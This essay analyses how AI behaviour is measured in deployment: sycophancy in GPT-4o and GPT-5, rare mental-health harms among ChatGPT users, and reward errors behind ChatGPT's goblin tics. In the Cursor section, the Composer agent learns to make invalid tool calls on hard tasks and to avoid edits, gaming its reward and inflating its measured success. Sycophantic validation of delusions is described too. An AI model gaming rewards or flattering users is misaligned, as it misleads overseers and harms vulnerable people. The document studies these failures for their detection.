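In its May account, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to experts' impressions, improve its experiments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first explanation, it had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

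The best evidence of change is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also examined a random sample of responses from early A/B tests to measure the prevalence of sycophancy, a metric the April test had lacked. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

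The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had again trained the model on something close to what it then measured. If the test used the same definition of sycophancy as the reward, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that definition covered. The system card doesn't report an absolute prevalence, so a 69% reduction could mean a fall from 30% of responses to about 9%, or from 3% to about 1%.

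The definition of sycophancy can reverse how models rank. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) discusses two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. One mainly measured whether a model agreed with false claims. The other also measured softer behavior, such as validating a person's feelings or accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on the first test and the least on the second. Most such tests also query models through the developer interface rather than the app that ordinary users see. OpenAI avoids that problem when it measures sycophancy in live A/B tests.

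An average over all conversations can also hide differences between topics. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the results on his blog. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An operator who checked only the overall rate would miss the higher rates on topics where people may be most easily misled.

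Pressure to please users returned soon after GPT-5's launch. People had found the model too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer, adding remarks such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's assurance that sycophancy had not risen, again relative to the last version, in this case the previous GPT-5 personality. Some users still say that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, although a reporter's five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support this.

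It is less clear that OpenAI changed how it uses feedback. The company said in August 2025 that it had. But in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo with goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the last stage of training. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of that approach.

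Using such signals again need not be a mistake if a separate test limits flattery. Outsiders will find it harder to verify the promise to let experts' concerns block a launch, because companies seldom announce the versions they decide not to release. More evidence may come from the courts and regulators. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

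### Do return rates measure usefulness?

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends one of the metrics that had favored HH. The company says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It says it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, because less time in the product often means that ChatGPT did its job.

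There is a good case for using return visits as a metric. People who keep getting bad code or wrong answers have a reason to switch to a rival chatbot, and returning takes more commitment than pressing a thumbs-up button. Kohavi and colleagues recommended a similar metric, sessions per user, for the search engine Bing.

But people can recognize a useless search result more easily than bad personal advice. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had received sycophantic advice were more willing to use the same chatbot again, even though the advice had made them less inclined to repair a quarrel. The study measured only what people intended after one conversation, but users did actually return to HH more often.

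A person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that earlier training on user signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Yet prerelease versions trained heavily on those signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. The model may still have become more useful in ways those tests didn't cover, such as explaining things clearly. Lambert suggests that even HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

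He also argues that OpenAI made an honest error rather than setting out to hook users, and says that the people who train chatbots' behavior are not thinking about retention. That may be true, but if managers choose among candidate models partly by how often users return, they will tend to pick models that bring people back, whatever the trainers intended.

An analyst can't distinguish help from dependence using the average return rate. Suppose 40% of users return on a typical day. An improvement that makes everyone 3% more likely to return raises the rate to 41.2%. So does flattery that leads 2% of users to return every day instead of on 40% of days. An analyst could tell these apart by plotting how many days each person returns, because the first change shifts everyone slightly while the second creates a small group of daily users. Separating coding from personal conversations would also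 help, since a programmer can check an answer by running the code.

OpenAI could also ask people weeks later whether the advice had helped. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". A survey could record that regret, which a rating given before the user sent the message would miss. The survey would not identify people who never realize the advice was bad. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may still be grateful for the advice a month later.

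## Measuring signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users

When people began emailing Sam Altman in March 2025 about their revelations from ChatGPT, OpenAI could not tell how many other users were having similar conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The two reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

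Those cases were serious enough to justify an investigation, but they could not show how common such crises were. OpenAI estimated their frequency from a sample of conversations only after releasing GPT-5 in August, and published the results on October 27. It published no comparable estimate for the spring, when ChatGPT still ran on the more flattering GPT-4o, so its figures can't show whether flattery had increased the number of users in distress.

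### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for users active in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
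|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people showed more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each problem appears in conversation, consulted outside clinicians about its definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations. It calls the result an "initial analysis" and warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It also says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The announcement doesn't include the sample size, the system's error rates or a margin of error.

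Distress among users doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT misbehaved. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of ChatGPT's many users will have them. The estimate would count both a user who shows signs of mania because ChatGPT encouraged a delusion and one who was already ill and received good advice. To find misbehavior, an analyst has to look at how the model answered.

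OpenAI also estimates that, in real traffic, an update to GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations than the August version. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These results don't contradict each other, because they used different conversations and different comparison models. None of them shows how often ChatGPT fails an ordinary user in distress, because the 65% figure is only a relative reduction and OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

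The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Two reviewers who each rejected 30% of responses at random would agree 58% of the time. Software trained to match clinicians' judgments can't be much more reliable than those judgments.

### How many users a rare harm takes

Suppose OpenAI wants an A/B test to reveal whether a new model increases signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% of users to 0.084%. The earlier sample-size formula gives

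n ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 571,000 users per group

For a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users, detecting a 20% increase takes about 40 million users per group. Using the average of the two groups' rates instead of the baseline rate would increase both figures by about 10%.

Both samples contain the same expected number of cases. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1. If r is the proportional rise to detect, then d = rp, and the formula simplifies to

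n ≈ 16 / (r²p), so np ≈ 16 / r²

Here np is the expected number of affected people in each group. To detect a 20% rise (r = 0.2), the test needs about 400 affected people per group, however rare the harm. A group of 100,000 users would contain about 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania, which is enough to detect a rise of about 50% but not 20%.

OpenAI can easily find 571,000 users, less than 0.1% of its weekly total. Few other companies could test for a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000. Even for OpenAI, giving an untested model to 40 million people would defeat much of the purpose of testing it.

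A common behavior that contributes to a rare harm is therefore a better early signal than the harm itself. In April 2025, the 700 or so labeled responses per version in the earlier example would have been enough to detect the rise in sycophancy. Waiting for a change in the number of users with delusions would have required hundreds of times as many observations, and some of those users would already have been harmed.

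### Why most flags can be false

These sample sizes assume that the operator can tell who is in distress. Two rates measure how well a detection system does this. Sensitivity is the share of affected users that the system flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected users that it doesn't flag.

Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 99.9%, and 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. For every million users:

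- 700 show signs, and the system flags 630 of them
- 999,300 do not, and the system wrongly flags about 999 of them

The system flags 1,629 people, of whom 39% show real signs of mental distress. A dashboard that used the raw flag rate would put prevalence at 0.163%, more than twice the true figure.

The false flags also make changes harder to detect. If real cases rose by 20%, the flag rate would rise by only about 8%, because the number of false flags would stay almost constant. Detecting that smaller change would take about 1.6 million users per group, nearly three times as many as with perfect labels.

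Statisticians have a standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to language models that label other models' outputs:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, and the denominator adjusts for missed cases. With the numbers above, the estimate is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or 0.070%, which matches the true rate.

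Now suppose the analyst believes specificity is 99.85%, an error of only 0.05 percentage points. The same flag rate then gives an estimate of about 0.014%, roughly one-fifth of the true figure. For 800 million users, that is about 115,000 people instead of 560,000. If the analyst believes specificity is 99.8%, the estimate becomes negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate.

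An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If the analyst assumes 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.070% to 0.079%. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) also found that specificity affected bias more than sensitivity did in simulations of antibody surveys.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether 0.07% is a raw flag rate or a corrected estimate. If it is a raw rate, false alarms can't have affected more than about 0.07% of users, so specificity must be at least 99.93%. The true prevalence could still be about 0.02% if specificity were 99.95% and sensitivity 90%, or 0.14% if there were no false alarms and the system missed half of the real cases.

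### Checking the labels

People have to label a sample by hand to find out how often the software is wrong. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, they have to check about 15,000 unaffected users, and an error of that size can still change the answer fivefold, as in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues found that another method, prediction-powered inference, gives more precise results than Rogan–Gladen. Reviewers label a random sample, measure how much the software overcounts or undercounts in it, and adjust the software's result for everyone by that amount. But with the error rates above and 10,000 hand-labeled users, the estimate would still be 0.070% plus or minus 0.064 percentage points.

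Reviewing only the users flagged by the software takes less work. Checking 400 of them would show that 39% of flags are correct, give or take 5 points. Multiplying this by the flag rate gives the share of all users who are correctly flagged, 0.063%, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.070%. This avoids estimating specificity, but the analyst still needs to know how many cases the software misses. In the example it misses 70 people per million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one or none of them. Pinterest's risk-weighted sampling could find more, provided its risk score doesn't miss the same people.

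People also have to read the messages, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing ones it is supposed to review.

A low flag rate can also be falsely reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that monitored agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. In one batch, the monitor flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true rate from that result, because the monitor would flag nothing whether failures were absent or it couldn't recognize them.

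The labeling software's error rates may also change with the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an operator can reuse one set of measured error rates for several models only if the software makes the same errors on all of them. GPT-5 challenges delusions more than GPT-4o did. If the software partly relies on ChatGPT's replies to recognize a delusion, it may flag fewer of GPT-5's conversations even when as many users are delusional. The operator could then mistake a change in the labels for an improvement in users' health.

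Heavy users can also appear more distressed than other users when they are not, because they have more conversations that the software could wrongly flag. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 conversations and counts a user as affected if it flags any of their conversations that week. Someone with 20 conversations has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, while someone with 200 has a 1% chance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) identified a similar bias in long conversations, which contain more messages for the software to misread, and used a separate analysis to adjust for it.

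### What OpenAI and MIT learned about heavy users

The study by Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was OpenAI's first investigation of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It began in late 2024, months before the emails to Altman, and focused on a new voice mode that sounded more human. The researchers used software to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name.

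Most people rarely triggered these classifiers. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, the cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth's conversations. For a few people, they appeared in more than half of conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in a platform-wide average.

They also received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from randomly selected voice users and 1,743 from the heaviest users. The two groups' answers were broadly similar, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so the results may not represent all users. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with the emotional classifiers' labels. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect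 something real.

The researchers then ran a 28-day trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes in detail. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. Each participant agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, nonpersonal or open-ended).

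By the end of the month, people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so loneliness might have led people to use ChatGPT more (reverse causation), or something else might have caused both.

Heavy users can be more likely than light users to become lonelier even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup during the trial. Half of them become heavy users, as do 50 of the other 900. Regardless of usage, loneliness increases for 60% of the people who had a breakup and 20% of everyone else. Then 40 of the 100 heavy users become lonelier (30 with a breakup and 10 without), compared with 200 of the 900 light users, or 22%. Heavy users are therefore nearly twice as likely to become lonelier.

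The trial weakens one version of this explanation. People who were less social at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. But people with low starting scores also tended to become more social, as extreme scores often move back towards the average. The starting difference should therefore have made heavy users look slightly better. Fang and colleagues still found the link with heavy use after adjusting for starting scores, though that adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup.

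Random assignment did affect how long people talked. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those using text. But a voice may affect loneliness in ways other than prolonging conversations, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of time.

The trial also had no group that did not use a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized less, and both changes could reflect the season. The trial was also far too small to study psychosis. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 would contain fewer than one such person on average.

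The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The critics were right that the study had not shown that heavy use caused harm. But OpenAI could have tested break reminders by showing them to a random half of the heavy users who agreed to take part, then surveying both halves a month later. That would have addressed the critics' objection, and a break reminder carries little risk even if it doesn't help.

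### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

Anthropic's study of Claude comes closer to measuring misbehavior, because it examined what the model said as well as the state of the user. Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

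Sharma and colleagues found that about 0.076% of Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The 0.076% of conversations can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of users who showed signs of illness.

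The rate varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so more coding conversations could lower the overall rate even if Claude's personal advice did not improve.

In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often validated what users already believed. The users then came back with larger claims. In most of the groups of similar conversations examined, the distortion grew as the conversation continued. An operator who labels single responses may miss this pattern, because each reply may go only slightly further than the one before.

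The software also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many people who come to harm never return to tell Claude about it. But false alarms could make the figures too high. If the software wrongly identified a distorted belief in 1 of every 5,000 conversations (0.02%), those errors would account for about two-fifths of the 0.048%. The published margin of error, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only chance in the sample. The researchers also found that more than 95% of the software's severity ratings were within one level of human labels on a four-level scale. That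 standard counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success, so the result is weak evidence that the "severe" ratings are accurate.

The above-average user ratings described earlier held even when users had actually adopted a distorted belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore mainly help detect harms that users recognize.

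Anthropic's training did not reliably correct for this. The researchers tested a preference model, software that scores responses during training, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When it chose the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random.

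### Why clinicians think the estimates may be too low

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said that constant validation is especially dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. That range isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because it includes everyone who might be susceptible, most of whom will not have a crisis in any given week.

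OpenAI's weekly figure understates how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.07% of users show signs each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to narrow the range.

The detection system may also miss people whose messages seem normal one at a time. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab helped test GPT-5, said the model was better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had acknowledged in August 2025 that the company's safeguards sometimes fell short, including in long conversations. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". If ChatGPT has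 trouble detecting these patterns, the software that counts distressed users may too.

*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Hospital records can identify such people, but a chatbot company that looked for vulnerable users by their psychiatric history would probably miss many of them. The figure doesn't prove that chatbots trigger first episodes, because first-episode patients may simply be more likely to use chatbots. To check this, the 61% should be compared with the share of first-episode patients among all psychosis patients who use chatbots.

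OpenAI says these conversations are extremely rare, and that ChatGPT can offer people a supportive space and direct them to friends, family or professional care. Altman wrote that there can be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The company has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests can measure whether a new model handles known situations better, but not how many users are in them.

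In October 2025, Platformer called on OpenAI to publish new figures within a year, so that outsiders could see whether the changes had reduced the harms OpenAI was tracking. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer prevalence estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the old rate of 0.07%, about 630,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that rate still applies.

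## Two reward errors found by counting: ChatGPT and Cursor

Counting how often a chatbot writes "goblin" doesn't take the clinical training needed to judge whether a message shows signs of mania. Simple counts like this exposed two errors in the reward signals used in training. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and other creatures, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that its agent was editing less and less code.

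### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring although the conversation gives little reason for it. An OpenAI safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

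OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming and did not pursue them further. It has not published the absolute rate, but a 175% rise could mean going from 4 mentions per 100,000 responses to 11. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that change takes about 245,000 responses from each version, which is very little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only because one researcher happened to come across them.

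An operator could instead compare the frequency of every word in the old and new models' responses. Wu and colleagues describe a study that tracked unexpected rises in vocabulary across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. If an operator tested 50,000 words at the 5% level, chance would produce about 2,500 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all of them, and the operator would need a sample only about four times as large to detect the same change.

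Interpreting the resulting list would be harder, because many words become more common for good reasons. Wu and colleagues warn that raw counts mean little without a comparison text written for a similar purpose. When OpenAI later looked for other creature words, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

### Finding the source by slicing

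GPT-5.4, released by March 2026, mentioned goblins much more often. The user pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word appeared in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages of one chat. Other users in the thread guessed that the model was using the word as a compact metaphor for messy systems, or that OpenAI had planted it as a watermark. They could only speculate because each saw only their own conversations.

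OpenAI could compare slices, or subsets of its traffic. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to acknowledge that the world is strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

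On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

The other personalities fit the same pattern. An OpenAI chart shows that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default personality. They fell in the two most businesslike ones, Efficient and Professional.

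Based on these figures, slicing would probably have shown much less a few months earlier. Nerdy's rate rose by 3,881%, or to about 40 times its earlier level. If the rate in the rest of ChatGPT rose by 64%, as it did for the default personality, and Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same, then Nerdy responses under GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses. Nerdy would have supplied about 8% of all mentions, which an analyst could easily have attributed to its playful instructions.

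A slice shows where a problem is concentrated, but it may differ from the rest of the data in several ways. People who choose the Nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. Its instructions encourage colorful language, and OpenAI may have trained the model differently for that setting. Goblin mentions dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. If Nerdy's former users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. The actual drop is evidence against users' interests as the explanation, since the same people presumably kept talking about the same things.

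But the drop could also have misled OpenAI, because retiring the personality removed most of the goblin mentions while leaving the model's underlying tendency in place. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired Nerdy.

### From the slice to the reward

Mentions of goblins and gremlins had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause. Its engineers used Codex to search outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs that did not. Comparing outputs within the same task prevented a reward signal from appearing to favor goblins merely because they came up in easier tasks.

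The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unrelated to creatures would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). Even with only 21 datasets, an unrelated signal would score that high just over 1% of the time. OpenAI was comparing more than one signal, which makes a coincidence somewhat likelier, but the Nerdy personality also had the most goblins.

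A mild preference in a reward can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose 2% of outputs mention a goblin, and each round of training doubles the odds of such an output. After five rounds, about 40% of outputs mention one.

The reward explains the goblins in Nerdy but not those elsewhere, since OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore measured how often the model mentioned creatures during training with and without those instructions, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy, and says later training could have reinforced it because the training examples included the model's own outputs, some of which contained goblins. A search of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins.

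The figures from ordinary use fit this account less well, because mentions grew about 40-fold in Nerdy but only by 64% in the default personality. Perhaps the default had its own instructions or rewards that limited the habit. Other researchers have begun to study this kind of transfer deliberately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training set in which a small model, instructed to be nerdy and playful, mentions a goblin when answering ordinary questions, such as what time it is in Perth.

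OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it knew the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. If the November check counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem within a few weeks but took at least four more months to diagnose it.

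Outsiders who discovered the instruction in April tried to work out why it was there. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes tests in which one person asked five GPT models several short questions, repeating each question ten times per model. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the three newest models never mentioned a goblin. When asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The tester took the results as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause, shortly before OpenAI published its explanation.

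These tests were too small to rule much out. A model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers would still give ten answers in a row without mentioning them about 6% of the time. The test prompts were also directly about creatures and words, whereas ChatGPT used goblins as metaphors while discussing other things. Arena, a site where people compare models, did find that creature words became more common in its traffic. When a habit depends on context, counting how often it appears in ordinary conversations can be more sensitive than a test written to provoke it.

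The goblin references were mostly harmless, but training a model's personality can also cause errors that a word count would not detect. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes had consequences, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

### An agent retrained every five hours

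OpenAI's models came out months apart, but Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent, Composer, several times a day. Cursor had already trained its autocomplete feature on whether people accepted its suggestions, and says the feature handled more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company extended this approach to Composer.

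Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the result on a set of test tasks, and releases it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training works best on data from the version being trained, and a slower cycle would mean training on data from a version Cursor had already replaced.

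The main attraction is realism, because Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. A model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then try tricks there to earn a better reward, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

### Failures that dropped out of the data

Composer works by making tool calls, such as a request to read a file. Sometimes it makes an invalid call, which the software cannot carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

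Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1 and a failed task earns −1. If q is the chance of success, an honest attempt earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, the average reward for an attempt is −0.6. Cursor discards examples with broken calls, so a broken call gets a reward of 0, which is higher. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Training makes failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, including broken calls, which training never discourages.

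Discarding the examples would also distort the success rate. Suppose users give Composer 700 easy tasks and 300 hard ones, and it can solve 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Tasks counted | Tasks solved | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer attempts every task | 1,000 | 690 | 69% |
| Composer breaks its calls on hard tasks, and Cursor discards them | 700 | 630 | 90% |
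| Composer breaks its calls on hard tasks, and Cursor counts them as failures | 1,000 | 630 | 63% |

Users get 60 fewer solved tasks, while the measured success rate rises by 21 percentage points. An analyst could catch this by checking whether the number of scored tasks matches the number users submitted.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call then gets a reward of −1 and an attempt at a hard task gets −0.6, so attempting the task is better than making a broken call.

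Cursor faced a similar choice about runs that exceed the maximum length. It kept them in its training data after small tests showed no benefit from leaving them out, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The report also cites researchers who left such runs out and saw the model's outputs grow too quickly, as one might expect if exceeding the limit carries no penalty.

### Fewer edits and better scores

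The other fault was that part of Composer's reward depended on the code it changed, so the model could not lose points for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

Some of that is desirable. If a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model does best to edit when the edit is more likely to be good than bad, and to ask otherwise. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in Cursor's actual reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and the editing rate would have collapsed if they had left it alone. They don't describe the quirk. A reward that penalized bad edits but gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, because an edit could never score better than a question.

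The share of edits that users keep is a natural measure of quality, but it can rise while the agent becomes less useful. The amount of lasting work an agent does is a product of two rates:

lasting edits per request = edits per request × share of edits kept

Suppose Composer edits code in 80 of every 100 requests and users keep 80% of those edits, or 64. If Composer then makes only the safest 40 of those 80 edits and users keep 90% of them, the number kept falls to 36. An analyst who tracked only the percentage of edits kept would see an improvement from 80% to 90%.

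Cursor caught the fault because it also monitored the editing rate, and it changed the reward to stabilize that rate. Jackson and colleagues give no dates, so the delays are unknown. Releasing a new version every five hours can make such a decline harder to notice if the operator compares each version only with the last one. If every new version edited 0.5% less often than its predecessor, a week of 33 versions would take the editing rate from 80% to about 68%. Detecting the first of those drops on its own would take about 160,000 requests per version. As with ChatGPT's growing flattery, the operator would see the decline much sooner by comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

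The same caution applies to Cursor's evidence that real-time training works. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The improvement may well be real, but an agent could also improve all three numbers by asking more questions and making fewer, safer edits. The result would be more convincing alongside the editing rate from the same test.

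### Do real users expose reward hacking?

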